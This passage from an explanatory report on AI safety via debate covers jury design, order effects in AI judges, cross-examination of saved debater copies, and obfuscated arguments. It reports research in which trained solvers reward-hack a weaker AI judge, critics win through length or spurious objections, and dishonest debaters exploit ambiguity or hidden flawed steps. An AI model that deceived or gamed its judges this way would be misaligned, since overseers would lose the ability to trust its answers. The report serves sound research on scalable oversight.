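| 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 29% |

In this example, whether a jury is better than a single judge depends on how often the debater steers the debate to a question that misleads people. If a quarter of debates end on such a question, a jury of seven is right 61% of the time overall and a single judge 55%. If three-quarters do, the jury is right 39% of the time and the judge 45%.

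A persuasive style can do similar damage. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical devices moved human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. If a device raised each juror's chance of choosing a side from 50% to 58.6%, a seven-person jury's chance of choosing that side would rise from 50% to 68%.

Jurors with different blind spots offer some protection. Suppose the misleading question fools only three of the seven jurors. If those three are right 40% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 53% of the time, compared with 29% if the question fools all seven. An organisation could look for such jurors by giving candidates test questions with known answers and choosing people who rarely make the same mistakes. But training may lead debaters to questions unlike any in the test, on which the jurors could make the same mistakes.

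A mistake shared by most of a group can survive a debate. In Carro and colleagues' human groups, the majority was right after the debate 83% of the time when most members began with the true general belief, but 42% of the time when most began with the false one.

### Earlier ratings, simultaneous turns and swapped order

In the experiments by Rahman's and Carro's teams, all the judges recorded an answer before the debate. Neither team had a comparison group that skipped this step, so their results can't show whether it improves the final verdict. The support for it as a safeguard comes from human panels. But a grant reviewer's preliminary score is an expert opinion worth including in an average, whereas the judges in the experiments by Carro's team were right only about half the time before the debate.

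In AI debates, the answers jurors give before the debate are more useful as a check on the debaters. If an organisation includes some questions whose answers it knows, it can see whether debates move jurors towards the truth or away from it. With only a final verdict, it can't tell whether a juror who is wrong was misled by the debate or was wrong from the start.

Simultaneous turns, in which both debaters see only the previous rounds, keep either one from tailoring an argument to what the other has written in the current round. Carro and colleagues used them because their earlier work suggested that an AI judge favoured whichever debater wrote second. The precaution is sensible, but their 2026 experiments did not include debates with alternating turns, so they don't measure how much it helps.

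Simultaneous voting has not been tested directly with human juries in AI debates, so the case for it rests on analogy with other panels. The FDA switched to it in 2007, which probably made committee votes more independent. Carro and colleagues sorted judges into groups only after the judges had answered without seeing one another's answers, and no comparison group voted in turn. Votes are easy to hide when jurors work online, so the lack of a direct test is a poor reason to avoid simultaneous voting.

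Better evidence supports swapping the order of the arguments, although it comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues presented every debate twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. The results below are for judges instructed to hold the true general belief.

| AI judge | Right when the true side came first | Right when the true side came second |
|---|---|---|
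| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 96% |

For Gemma, the advantage of coming first is a signed shift of 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect, so this weakness may occur mainly in small models.

Swapping the order of the arguments stops either side from benefiting consistently, but it doesn't make the judge better. Gemma's average over the two orders is only 46%. An organisation using human jurors could show each order to half of them, so that a preference for the first argument would split the jury instead of pushing them all the same way.

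### Cross-examining a saved copy

Developers can save a copy of an AI debater partway through a debate and let the opponent cross-examine that copy, which has no record of what happened next. A witness in court, by contrast, remembers what he has already said and can often guess what the lawyer is trying to prove. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, developed cross-examination with saved copies after running debates between people who stood in for AI systems. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

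Researchers found that dishonest debaters could win by being ambiguous. Suppose a debater says that a bridge is "safe". When the opponent points out that an earthquake would destroy it, the debater replies that "safe" meant safe in ordinary traffic. Later, the debater argues that the city needs no earthquake plan because the bridge is safe. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask a copy of the debater, saved just after the first statement, what "safe" meant. The copy was saved before the later arguments, so it can't choose the meaning that suits them, and the judge can hold the debater to its answer.

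UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* notes that more recent human experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, left this procedure out, and asks whether new experiments with people can reproduce its benefit. Such experiments can only approximate the procedure, because human debaters can't deliberately forget the previous few minutes. It should be easier to run with AI debaters, but so far the support for it comes from debates between people.

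The evidence for letting the judge ask questions is less promising. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with AI judges, which they say agrees with what Khan and colleagues found. A judge who has missed a flaw may not know what to ask, whereas the opposing debater does.

The UK AI Security Institute has suggested also using a saved copy to defend against judge hacking. The opponent could overrule the human judge on a small share of questions, say 1%, so a debater could win only with an argument that held up even if the judge was wrong on those questions. The opponent can't list every question in advance, so the saved copy would determine whether to overrule the judge on each question as it came up. The organisers would also test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it wasn't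 overruling too many.

This defence works only if people are wrong on no more than 1% of the questions from which the organisers draw that sample. People may meet that standard on everyday questions but not on the ones that trained debaters choose. A commenter on the post also objected that if the opponent picks the 1% after learning what the debate is about, it might overrule every answer that supports a true claim, and the honest debater could never win. The proposal is theoretical, and the post reports no experiments.

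### Checking claims separately

The case for having debate judges score arguments against fixed criteria also rests only on analogy with other panels so far. In the debate experiments by Khan, Rahman, Liu and Carro's teams, human judges gave an overall verdict and did not score parts of the argument separately. Judges could adapt the mediating assessments protocol by listing the claims that matter most and marking each one as confirmed, refuted or impossible to check before they choose a winner.

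Elasky and colleagues provide indirect support. In their experiments, one AI system proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second said whether it agreed, and a weaker one judged whether the solution was right. Adding the second system clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of debaters and judge they tested, and had no detectable effect in the other two.

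In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic claimed that a program failed on a certain input, the judge worked through that input. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement. These judges also did much less checking once a critic was present. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful, and a form that prompts the judge to check each important claim might prevent this.

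Where the critic helped, judges became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and people may not behave like these judges, but an organisation can run the same test on its own jurors before relying on debate. It needs problems with known answers, a measure of whether the critic spots errors better than the jurors do, and a record of how often the jurors check the critic's claims.

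Rebuttals had no measurable effect on these judges. A solution and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, which would save human jurors a lot of reading. However, the debaters had not been trained to win, so the result does not show how rebuttals would affect a debater learning from the judge's verdicts.

### Training against the judge

A debater will exploit a particular judge's weaknesses only by chance unless it has been trained against that judge. If long answers win slightly more often during training, the system receives slightly more reward for them, and after thousands of rounds it may write little else. A procedure that works well with today's debaters could therefore fail with debaters trained against the same jurors.

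*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a weaker AI model as the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The researchers used mathematics problems so that they could check every answer, but they kept the correct answers out of the debate training.

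In the comparison condition, a system wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate condition, another copy of the system wrote a critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, and the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a system trained on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts. Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap.

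The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more in practice because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on questions without known answers, so they don't know when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, since the debate condition used a learning rate a quarter as high and spent half of its training on critiques, but that would not by itself explain the higher peak.

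Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to get these results. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit on critiques and rebuttals is therefore one of the few procedures with direct support from training, although the judge was an AI model.

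Another round of argument may also help more in training than the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the solver hacked it faster, but letting the solver answer the critique offset this.

The judge in these experiments never changed, but people can learn. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compared fixed judges with learning judges on an image classification task. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the AI systems grew more capable, while the accuracy of debate held steady. When the judges also trained on the arguments they faced, consultancy did about as well as debate. Human jurors might benefit in the same way if organisers regularly told them which debates had misled them, although this too requires questions with known answers.

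Cost limits how much of this work people can do. At the $4.50 per verdict that Liu and colleagues paid, having seven jurors judge each of 10,000 debates would cost $315,000 and take 17,500 hours. Developers could let an AI judge supply most of the rewards and send a random sample of debates to a human jury. If the jury and the AI judge disagreed more often as training went on, that would suggest the debaters were exploiting one of them.

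### Arguments whose flaws are hard to find

Even unbiased jurors can judge wrongly if nobody can show them the mistake in an argument. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If it must challenge one step and can only guess, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the jurors see a sound step and conclude that the objection failed. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, natural ways of breaking a debate into smaller questions run into this problem.

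*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different roles for the two debaters. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way until they reach something a person can judge.

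In the 100-step argument, the estimator could give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator would then have shown that the argument is weak without finding its flaw. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that particular estimates were too low.

The example also shows why the method needs an extra assumption. If the estimator had estimated 99.9% for each step, the chance that the whole argument was correct would have been 90%. A difference of less than one percentage point per step, too small for a person to judge, would decide the debate. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, those where small changes in the estimates don't greatly change the conclusion. A prover with a true claim has to find a stable argument for it, and some true claims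 may not have one.

The UK AI Security Institute's agenda describes the method as untested and proposes trying it with human participants. It also suggests testing how small changes in a debate affect the outcome. Jurors would still have to judge the last small claim, so a jury with shared blind spots could go wrong there too. The institute's paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.
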